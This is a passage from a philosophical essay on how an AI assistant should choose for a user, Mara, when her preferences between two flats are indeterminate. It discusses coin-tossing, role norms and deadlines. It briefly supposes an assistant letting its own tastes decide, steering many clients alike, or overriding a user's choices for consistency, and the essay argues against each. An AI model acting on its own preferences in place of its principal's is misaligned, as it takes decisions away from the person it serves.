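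Wang is more cautious and doesn't reach a verdict. A machine that could change its own objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours, and it would be harder to understand. We might also want to reserve some trade-offs for people. On the other hand, people won't always be available, and picking at random isn't always appropriate. Wang thinks AI systems will have to be able to resolve hard choices if we ever want to hold them accountable for those choices, because randomising breaks the link between a system's internal state and what it does.

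A simpler objection applies when an assistant is choosing. If it deliberated and came to prefer X, that preference would be its own. Mara asked it to act on her preferences, and her weight would still be indeterminate.

### Picking for another person

When Mara chooses between X and Y for herself, she can follow a whim, because it is her own and she will live with the result. If the assistant follows a whim, Mara still has to live with the result, which makes sure losses harder to excuse. Someone who turns down both of Elga's bets gives up their own money, as perhaps they are entitled to do, but an assistant that turns down both deals gives up something of Mara's. It can't decide for her that she doesn't mind losing small gains, though she can tell it not to bother with them.

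The assistant also shouldn't use its own tastes to decide between X and Y. The best-on-some rule permits both, so an assistant that likes quiet could choose the quiet flat every time without breaking the rule. A letting agent who earns a larger commission on X could do the same. Mara could never show that the agent had gone against her preferences, because no single choice is determinately worse for her. But she could still object to the agent's reason, because she asked for someone to act on her preferences, and the agent isn't entitled to follow their own interests when her preferences leave the choice open.

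Thoma finds a similar problem in economics. When people's preferences are indeterminate, analysts who want a precise measure of welfare have to fill the gap, and they tend to use their own values. Some assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier snack. Others treat departures from risk neutrality as errors. Thoma accepts that there may be good reasons to favour health or risk neutrality, but thinks analysts should say that they are no longer just deferring to people's attitudes. In public policy, Thoma would also put such decisions under democratic control.

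An adviser who fills in a person's indeterminate preferences can also end up correcting choices that weren't mistakes. In Thoma's example, someone moves back and forth between two flats when it is indeterminate which they should prefer. If they lose nothing by moving, they haven't acted against their interests. An assistant that made Mara stay in one flat to keep her choices consistent would be interfering without benefiting her.

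Tossing a coin keeps the assistant's tastes out of the decision, as long as it tosses once between whole plans and not separately for each deal. Keeping its tastes out matters more when the assistant is software that serves many people. If it habitually favours quiet, thousands of clients with indeterminate preferences will all end up in quiet flats, even though each choice was permissible. A coin would not push them all the same way. It would be better still if Mara told the assistant how to break ties, because the choice of tie-breaker would then be hers.

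Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, more generally, that AI systems should follow norms that suit their roles and that the people affected negotiate and agree on, instead of trying to match anyone's preferences. On their account, a good assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what a person wants. When the options seem incomparable, it helps the person make an informed choice and stays agnostic about which option is best.

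In their model of human decisions, people evaluate the options by different standards, weigh those evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide. This suggests that the assistant could measure the noise in each flat and time the walk to the shops, and leave the weighing to Mara.

Wang objects that role norms can themselves give rise to hard choices. For example, an assistant should keep Mara informed without pestering her, and there may be no exact rate at which to trade one against the other. The objection is right, but the norms can still be useful without ranking X and Y, as long as they specify who decides, what the assistant must tell Mara, and which reasons it may use if it has to decide alone. People can often agree on these things even when nobody can say which flat is better.

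The landlord's deadline still applies if the assistant stays agnostic. If the assistant can't reach Mara by Friday and she has left no instructions, it may sign for either flat. It should then tell her that it picked one, that her preferences didn't determine which, and how long she has to change the choice.
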